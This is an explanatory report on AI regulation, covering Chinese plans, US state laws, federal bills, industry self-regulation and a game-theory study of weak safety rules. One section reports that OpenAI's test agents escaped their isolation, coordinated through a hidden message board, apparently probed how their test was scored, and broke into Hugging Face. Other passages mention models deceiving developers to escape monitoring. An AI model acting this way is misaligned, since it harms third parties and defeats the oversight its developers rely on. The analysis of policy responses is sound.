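On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. According to *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (周, 2026), the government also plans separate legislation on the inputs that AI systems share (data, computing power and algorithms) and on important uses. Safety standards would cover the whole life of an AI system. The plan would therefore keep the distinction between the technology and its uses, and give it a firmer legal basis than interim measures provide.

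Wang also said the government would encourage developers and operators to disclose risks and report safety incidents and vulnerabilities. Reports from both could show whether a fault came from the model or from what an operator added to it. They would be especially useful after an update, when the original test results may no longer apply.

Wang also proposed that government departments recognise the results of each other's supervision, which could spare a company from proving the same thing to both the CAC and a health commission. But the two bodies need to know different things. If a health commission accepted a filing as evidence of medical safety, it would be relying on a test that may have included only 40 questions about accuracy and usefulness, none of which had to be about medicine.

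## American AI law: state model rules, state use rules and the bills in Congress

The United States has no general AI law either, and its states have acted before Congress on both models and their uses. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the developers of the most capable models. Colorado has a law for organisations that use software to make important decisions about people, and every state can apply older laws against discrimination and deception. For most of 2026, the leading federal proposals would have stopped states from regulating developers. The three main bills at the end of the year would instead add a federal regulator and let stricter state laws stand.

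### Three state laws for developers

California's SB 53 came first, and has been in force since January 2026. It covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million has four main duties:

- It must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and then follow it.
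- When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.
- It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company.
- It must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

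The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One example is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law also protects employees who report such risks.

These duties apply regardless of who buys the model or why. Under SB 53, the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable and writes the standard it must meet. Carmakers also certify their own vehicles, but against standards that NHTSA wrote. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework, but cannot reject a framework for being too lenient.

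New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December 2025 only with an amendment. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, consider the remaining differences minor but meaningful.

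One difference is the deadline for reporting an incident, which will be 72 hours for developers in New York. Another is that, from 1 January 2027, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, will oversee developers. They must register with the office, which can write further rules. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

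Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The state's attorney general will enforce it. From 2028, large developers will need an independent audit of their safety practices every year. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, notes that no other American jurisdiction requires one, and thinks the three states coordinated their laws.

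The audits could make up for the government's lack of AI expertise. California's emergency office is used to wildfires and earthquakes, and attorneys general employ lawyers rather than machine-learning engineers. An auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests described in its framework. But if the framework requires too few tests, a developer could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

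*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three laws and defends this modest approach. It argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a fair reason not to fix particular safety tests in a statute, but a weaker reason to deny regulators any power to act on what the documents reveal.

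### Colorado's law and older laws on use

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that regulated AI by its use. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help decide who gets a job, a home, health care or a place at school, and required both their makers and their users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 and, in May 2026, replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the developer xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

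Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision. It drops the 2024 law's duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and its mandatory impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It keeps requirements for transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*).

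Suppose a landlord in Denver rejects a tenant because of a score from screening software. Under the 2024 law, the landlord would have had to check the software for bias before relying on it. Under the new law, the tenant learns that software was involved and can seek a human review. This places more of the work on the tenant, who can't see the pattern across thousands of decisions from a single one.

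Federal laws against discrimination in employment, housing and credit apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim under a 1967 age-discrimination law. The claim alleged that the company's recruitment software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

These older laws sometimes apply to the supplier too. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant proceed with a claim against Workday, whose software screens candidates for many employers, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. States can also use consumer law against a company that exaggerates how well its AI works. Texas reached a settlement in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a very low error rate for software that summarised hospital patients' records.

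Such cases depend on somebody noticing the harm. A rejected applicant may never know that software was involved, so Colorado's notices could help people use the older laws. Many biased systems apply the same rule to everyone but exclude one group more often, which lawyers call disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases less priority, leaving more of them to states and private plaintiffs.

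### The case for putting Washington in charge of development

The White House wants to stop states from regulating AI models but let them keep most of their power to regulate how AI is used. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself displace state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to do it. Its recommendations would bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws that protect children.

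Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI companies, proposes much the same division. Under its plan, Congress would regulate model development, and each state would punish harmful uses within its borders.

The practical argument for national AI rules resembles the carmakers' argument for national standards. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so it would have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI risks "don't stop at state lines". The federal government also has secret information about weapons and foreign hackers that a state agency would struggle to get.

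The Constitution clearly allows Congress to regulate AI developers under its power over interstate commerce, but lawyers dispute how far states may go while Congress has not acted. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court decision, a state law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz argues that state rules on model development could fail this test because most of their costs fall outside the state.

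A 2023 Supreme Court ruling weakens that argument. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all of those pigs lived in other states. The Court upheld the ban, refusing to strike down a state law merely because it changes how businesses work in other states. Frazier, a legal scholar who testified to a House subcommittee in 2025, argues that muddled rulings on the Commerce Clause have created a "false impression" that the limits on states are looser than they are.

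SB 53 is probably safe under the 2023 ruling. A developer can use the same published framework in every state, so the burden is small. A state law banning a training method would be more open to challenge, since a developer could not comply in that state alone.

### The states' reply

State officials of both parties have opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws from a budget bill. That November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a similar proposal. They argued that states, unlike Congress, had acted on real harms, including those from chatbots that endanger children. Preemption without a federal replacement would leave nobody enforcing rules for developers, a danger similar to the one created by the 2004 mortgage rule.

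State laws for AI developers have so far not become the patchwork that companies feared. New York brought its law closer to California's, and Illinois built on both. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The companies' concern about a patchwork is better founded for laws on the use of AI, which vary more, but the White House would mostly leave those laws to the states.

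The line between development and use is also hard to draw. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. A company may have to retrain its model or add a filter to comply, so the law seems to regulate development, but the harm it addresses occurs in a conversation with one person in California. A federal ban on state "development" rules could lead to years of litigation over laws like this.

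Press coverage of the first detailed federal draft reflected this difficulty. Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have displaced state laws on model development for three years but not laws on use or deployment. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override existing state measures, including Illinois's SB 315. The two descriptions seem to conflict, because SB 315 regulates developers.

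### From preemption to a federal minimum

The June draft would have taken authority from the states and, in exchange, set federal rules that closely followed the three state laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. It would also have expanded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, CAISI would have had a budget of $100 million a year and supervised a system of private auditors.

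OpenAI proposed a similar exchange in the same week. Its plan for "reverse federalism", summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would copy the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then preempt the states. That would save developers from dealing with three regulators. But if the rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them, and states could no longer try stricter rules first.

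In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the developer provisions of their draft as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

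By early December, members of Congress had put forward three AI proposals that would not preempt stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, though Obernolte was no longer formally attached to it. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

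| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| What triggers its authority | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (July version) | Planning to release an advanced model | Putting a frontier model to use, inside or outside the company |
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators based inside the company |
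| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | Government approval | Compliance with government safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval, because a developer would need permission before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the state laws but adds a federal power to stop a dangerous model. The July version set the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, the same as California's law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

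The SAFE AI Act would involve the government most deeply in companies' internal work. Evaluators would test a model before its developer used it, even for the developer's own research. CAISI could limit how quickly a model's capabilities grow and require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A developer would also be liable if its model took unintended actions that harmed a third party.

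Private auditors who compete for developers' business may be reluctant to fail a client. Mortgage supervisors had a similar conflict of interest before 2008, because they depended on fees from the banks they oversaw. Government evaluators would avoid that conflict, but the government would have to recruit people whom AI companies pay very well. An evaluator who works inside one company every day may also come to share its view of the risks.

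In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy stresses that Utah could set its own safeguards. California could therefore require earlier incident reports, and Illinois could require its yearly audit. Under the 1966 car safety law, by contrast, states cannot go beyond a federal standard.

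All three bills concern the most capable models, so the agencies that oversee particular uses would keep their current responsibilities. The FDA would still decide whether a diagnostic tool is a medical device, and bank supervisors would still examine lending. These agencies would benefit from a federal model regulator only if it shared its findings with them. A bank supervisor who learned that a model often invents figures could then warn every bank that uses it, something British regulators cannot easily do today.

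None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Unfinished bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. If the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would take effect only 18 months later, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

### An industry regulator and the White House Accord

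Developers could also regulate themselves under government supervision, as American stockbrokers do. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that about 3,000 brokerage firms must join to deal with the public. It writes rules, tests individual brokers, inspects firms, and fines or expels those who break the rules. Members' fees pay for it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve its rules and can overturn its penalties.

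An AI version of FINRA could pay industry salaries and update its tests without waiting for Congress. But it would need a statute requiring developers to join, because FINRA's power comes from firms' legal duty to belong. If membership were optional, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision, so the government would have to keep meaningful control over serious penalties.

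The comparison with FINRA is less favourable on size, because no single broker dominates FINRA, while a body for the most capable AI models might have fewer than ten important members, and the largest would pay most of its budget. FINRA has also had trouble with the limits of its authority. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member, but he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA considered outside its jurisdiction. FINRA's own review in 2009 concluded that its examiners had come across suspicious facts and should have pursued them.

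The main federal arrangement for now is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

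The Accord will bring auditors into these companies a year before Illinois requires them, and it covers Nvidia, which is better known for chips than for models. But a company can withdraw without breaking the law. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission might be able to sue a company that publicly promised an audit and misled people about having had it. The commission could not use that law to make a company sign up or to demand a stricter audit than the one promised.

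### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", began during the company's own test of how well its AI agents could hack. OpenAI believed the agents were isolated from each other, but hundreds of them coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and many joined in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

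Hugging Face was the victim of another company's experiment, and none of the laws on use was designed for that situation. There was no customer, no bank or hospital deploying the agents, and no licensed professional to discipline. Colorado's law, for example, covers decisions about people's jobs and homes.

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws for developers in force at the time. It covers activity inside a company, because the safety framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its controls. If OpenAI had broken its own framework, California's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. But that is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and the law gives nobody the power to halt a dangerous test.

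OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in under SB 53. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The secret message board might qualify, but OpenAI could dispute that. By contrast, three of the four reporting triggers in the July version of the FRONTIER Act required no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Under a rule like that, a regulator would be more likely to learn of an escape before a worse one happened.

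Federal officials had little more power to act. CAISI had no general power to inspect a developer's experiments or order them stopped. Federal law makes it a crime to break into a computer, but prosecutors would generally have to prove that a person meant to do so, and the agents chose their target themselves. California's DMV could suspend Cruise's permits within weeks after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian, but no American regulator issues permits for testing AI agents.

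California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was a foreseeable result. A court can order a company to change its conduct as well as pay, and fear of similar suits may make other developers more careful. But the state will have to convince a judge of what proper containment would have been. A regulator with its own engineers could have settled that question before the test.

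The new bills would help to different degrees. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, so a developer could have run the same experiment while its application was pending. The SAFE AI Act would help more, since it covers internal use, allows emergency orders and would make OpenAI liable to Hugging Face. However, the agents escaped during a safety test, and all three bills would require more such tests. A federal regulator would therefore need authority over how developers contain their tests as well as over the results.

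## Competing proposals: regulate the use, the model or the company

Most of the bills in Congress would regulate the model. Some critics would rather regulate how people use AI, and others would regulate developers based on their size. Another proposal would make developers hand over their models to the businesses that build on them. The choice affects which harms a regulator can address and whether the regulated company can prevent them.

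### Rules on use

The risk a general-purpose model poses depends on how it is used. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares such models to Swiss army knives. No single rule governs knives. Airports keep them out of aircraft cabins, hospitals count them after surgery, and youth camps set age limits. Similarly, a restaurant can use a model to pass orders to the kitchen at little risk, but a wrong answer about allergens from the same model could kill a customer.

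Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) call general-purpose AI "a poor regulatory target" because rules on the model may miss where risk arises. A model's size is not a reliable guide to risk either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* points out that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one.

*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, a 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, adds a practical argument against regulating models, according to AI-Radar's summary. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, so licences and limits on publication would burden law-abiding companies and do little to restrain others. The article instead proposes sorting uses by risk and imposing heavier duties on the riskier ones.

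a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from Andreessen Horowitz, observes that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no special regime for making hammers. The firm's investments give it an interest in this approach, though that does not make the argument wrong. Many state legislators seem to share its preference. International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?* finds that most state activity on AI does not regulate how companies build it.

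The hammer comparison works less well when users cannot see what is wrong with the tool. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that training could give an advanced model dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving people, that users will rarely be able to detect. The user may even be the victim, and rules on how a bank uses a model do little good if the model defrauds the bank.

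Use rules can also cover too much. HB 1709, a bill Texas considered in early 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment of the site's algorithm, because it determines who sees the ad.

Better drafting could fix the Texas problem, for example by covering only final decisions. Use rules could also partly address hidden faults. A regulator could forbid banks to use a model for lending until someone had shown that it was safe, which would give the developer a reason to produce the evidence. California influenced Waymo's software in a similar way, by requiring permits to operate on its roads. But this pressure works only where somebody needs permission. It would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke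 into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test.

Coglianese and Crum's argument from AI's many functions supports regulating its use, but they want to regulate developers as well as users. They prefer "management-based" regulation, under which each company must plan how to find and control its own risks, follow the plan and keep revising it, while auditors check the work. They reject detailed instructions on how to build a model because no regulator could foresee enough of its uses. In their view, fixed performance standards suit only narrow, well-defined tasks, and liability comes after the harm.

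### Rules on the model

Jérémie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some risks "irreducibly, come from the model", according to openparliament.ca. He compared regulating such a model one use at a time to a losing game of whac-a-mole. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, that ability is present in every product built on it, so a health regulator and a banking regulator would each have to worry about it.

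Only the developer can provide some safeguards, because it chooses the training data, decides which requests the model should learn to refuse, and guards the weights against theft. A company that builds on the model can add filters and check the model's answers. But Benjamin Laufer, a researcher on AI regulation, explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that such a company cannot easily identify weaknesses it inherited. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also correct a fault for all its customers at once.

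Critics doubt that regulators can choose the right models or test them properly. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that certifying a model would mean predicting every tool it might use and every setting it might operate in, including tools that do not exist yet. The article proposes continuous safety management based on what happens in real use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on how a law would select which models to regulate. The usual measure is the amount of computing used in training, but some newer models gain much of their ability by spending longer on each question. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in SB 1047, a California bill from the same year. Training compute is also hard to define. Legislators would have to decide whether to count failed training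 runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data. Companies would also have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

A law could avoid such measures by applying only to models that have shown a dangerous ability, but developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities.

These are good objections to relying on one number or one test. They are weaker against the laws in California and the EU, which do not rely on computing power alone and impose duties that continue after release. A test before release can be worth having even if it misses some dangers, as a crash test is for cars. Published models are easy to copy and nobody can recall the copies, which is a reason to check a model before publication.

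### Rules on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers, whatever models they make. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. A regulator could then examine everything the company does that creates risk, including things that have little to do with any one model:

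- The company may guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it.
- An employee may sabotage the systems that the company relies on for safety.
- A skilled AI agent with no dangerous biological knowledge may work with a weaker model that has it, creating a risk that neither poses alone.
- Hundreds of small models may work together, although each is below the computing threshold.

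The Hugging Face break-in resembles the last example. An inspection of how OpenAI ran its tests might have found the weakness in its containment, while a test of one agent alone might have missed it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise banks because a bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's own controls fail. A medicine, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. AI is closer to the bank's product, because a developer keeps changing its models and the systems around them. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht also favours policy aimed at the companies that build models and at who controls data, computing power and models.

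Regulating the company also avoids arguments about whether an updated model is a new one, which under a model rule could determine whether the developer has to publish a safety report. The developer would instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and before a major decision that could create serious risk.

A developer might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at this level that the attempt would be obvious. A spending threshold enforced by a single regulator would also be harder to avoid than the charter-based rules for American mortgage lenders before 2008.

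The harder problem is a dangerous model from a company that spends too little to be covered. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, as Fast Company Middle East reports. A small firm could download and modify such a model for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that supervising the largest developers might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and admit they have no very good answer for the rest. But they argue that the most advanced developers would still pose risks of their own that society would need to know about. That justifies adding a company rule to the law, but not replacing rules on models and uses with it.

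### Handing over the model

In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022), Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, proposed a different way to match responsibility with knowledge. Under the proposal, a developer could sell a model for high-risk uses, such as hiring, medicine or lending, only if it gave the buyer the model itself and documentation of its data and training. The buyer could then bear full responsibility for the finished product.

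Most customers use a large model through a programming interface, sending questions to the developer's computers and paying by the amount of data they send. This makes thorough testing expensive and some kinds of examination impossible. A hospital software company that had the model on its own computers could run as many tests as it liked, remove parts of the model or alter it. The regulator would also have a single company to hold responsible. Because Engler would apply the rule to any pre-trained model in a high-risk use, the law would not need to define general-purpose AI.

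But every transfer creates another copy that someone could steal or misuse, and the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or cut off their access. Engler concedes that the plan does nothing against malicious uses such as fake pornography, and probably makes them "mildly worse". He would address those through other laws, such as rules for online platforms. That position was easier to defend in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, than it is for models that can find weaknesses in computer networks.

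A small company may also lack the engineers to examine the model, even if it has the weights. A more modest version would let developers keep the weights but require them to supply documentation and generous access for testing. The EU already requires the documentation. Buyers would know more than they do now, but making them responsible for everything would be harder to justify than if they had the weights.

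### How a weak rule on use can backfire

Engler's plan, like some use-based proposals, would put all the legal responsibility for safety on the company at the end of the chain. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* uses game theory to show that this can make a product less safe (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, *PNAS*, July 2026).

The game has two players. One is a developer with a general-purpose model, and the other is an application company that adapts it, perhaps to summarise doctors' notes. They act in this order:

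1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the application company or both.
2. The developer decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance, or withdraws.
3. The application company leaves the model as it is, improves it further or withdraws.
4. The product earns revenue, which the two companies share. If either has withdrawn, both get nothing.

A safer or better-performing product earns more, but each company pays for its own improvements. Each tries to maximize its profit, and the developer can predict what the application company will do.

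Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, the earlier version of the paper, include a simpler game about safety alone. Let *g* be the level of safety that the developer reaches and *s* the final level. If the companies split the revenue equally and the other quantities in the formulas are set to 1, their profits are:

- Developer: *s*/2 − *g*²
- Application company: *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)²

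The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the one before.

Without a rule, the application company adds 0.25 to whatever the developer has done, because beyond that point the extra cost exceeds its half of the extra revenue. The developer stops at 0.25 for the same reason. The product therefore reaches 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator requires the application company to bring the product's safety to at least 0.40, below the 0.50 it already reaches. The developer can then spend nothing on safety and leave all the work to the application company, which will do it because it still makes a small profit of 0.04 and would earn nothing by withdrawing. The developer's profit rises to 0.20, and the product's safety falls to 0.40.

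Without the rule, spending nothing would not have paid off for the developer, because the application company would have stopped at 0.25 and the developer would have earned only 0.125.

| Minimum level of safety | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the application company | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
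| 1 for the application company | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer and 1 for the application company | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, setting a minimum for the application company alone lowers safety if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. A much higher minimum raises safety, but the developer takes all the profit. With suitable minimums for both companies, the product is safer and both earn more than with no rule. The companies could not rely on a private promise to achieve this, because once the developer had paid for its part, the application company would profit by doing less. The regulator could also prevent the fall in safety by requiring only that the developer keep providing the 0.25 it already provided.

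The result is therefore an argument against weak rules on use alone. It assumes, among other things, that the application company can fully make up for what the developer leaves out. If a product needs a safeguard that only the developer can build, a developer that did nothing would lose its customers, because they could not comply with the rule. Supporters of model rules argue that such safeguards exist. Where they are right, weak rules on use are less likely to backfire in this way.

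The game also assumes that customers pay more for safety. If they did not, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, so a weak rule would have no investment to reduce. The game assumes strict enforcement too, so the developer knows that its partner will comply. It includes only one developer, and Laufer and colleagues accept that competition could weaken the effect, because application companies would prefer a supplier that had already done more of the safety work.

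The problem remains when the companies can bargain over the revenue. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of the game and found rules that backfired under three methods of bargaining, though the range of such rules was narrow and the losses of safety were modest. They also proved that every game with this kind of cost has some rule that would backfire, as long as both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation.

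They present this as a possibility and do not claim to have measured any law's effect. Britain's rules for banks that buy a model come fairly close to regulating only the application company. But the largest developers also have duties in the EU and California, which may limit how far they can cut back.

### Who should do the supervising

These proposals all leave open whether public officials or private bodies should check that companies comply. Victor Frimpong, of SBS Swiss Business School, treats this as a separate choice and compares how it is handled in five existing systems: Swiss anti-money-laundering supervision, American securities regulation, EU data protection, EU product assessment and market surveillance, and self-regulation in India's securities markets (Legal Theory Blog, *Frimpong on Supervising Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

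Frimpong finds that no arrangement suits every task. Private bodies suit limited, technical work, such as checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised. Public authorities should be directly involved where a task requires compulsion and public accountability, such as ordering a company to stop using a model. A mixed arrangement makes sense where a decision requires both expertise and legal power. For example, private specialists could test a model, and a public regulator could then decide whether the results justify blocking its release.

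Delegating supervision to a private supervisor means a public authority has to check that the supervisor is competent, independent and doing its work properly. Frimpong calls this "meta-supervision". The FDA's slow response to the manufacturers' reports on fast-acting fentanyl shows how a public authority can fail at it.

Frimpong's study compares the design of five systems and does not measure how much harm each prevents. It is more useful for assigning particular tasks than for choosing between rules on uses, models and companies.

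### Disagreements about the facts

Much of the dispute is about what causes serious failures. Supporters of use rules expect most of them to come from how and where a model is used, while supporters of model rules expect the worst to come from abilities and tendencies that a model acquires in training. Incident reports could help settle this if they recorded the model, the instructions and the tools involved. If the same failure appeared in many unrelated products built on one model, that would suggest the model was the cause.

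There is also disagreement about which faults a buyer can find in a model. Engler expects a company to find more once it has full access, while Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that users can detect the most worrying ones. Researchers could test this by planting a known fault in a model and comparing how often ordinary companies find it with full access and with only a programming interface.

A company rule works best if the most dangerous models come from a few rich developers. If smaller companies can soon match them cheaply, a spending threshold will miss much of the risk, and a computing threshold may too. Estimates of how long smaller companies will take to catch up therefore matter a great deal, and they may differ between abilities such as hacking and biology.

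The sides also disagree about costs. Andreessen Horowitz expects model rules to burden small developers, while Ball and Ramakrishnan expect use rules to discourage thousands of ordinary businesses from adopting AI. A high threshold for model rules would address much of the first concern by exempting most small developers. How much use rules discourage adoption depends on how many everyday decisions they cover.

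Nobody has shown whether developers do less about safety when the law regulates their customers. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing developers' safety work before and after their customers have to comply with the EU's high-risk rules, due in December 2027. The comparison will be imperfect because the developers have duties of their own.
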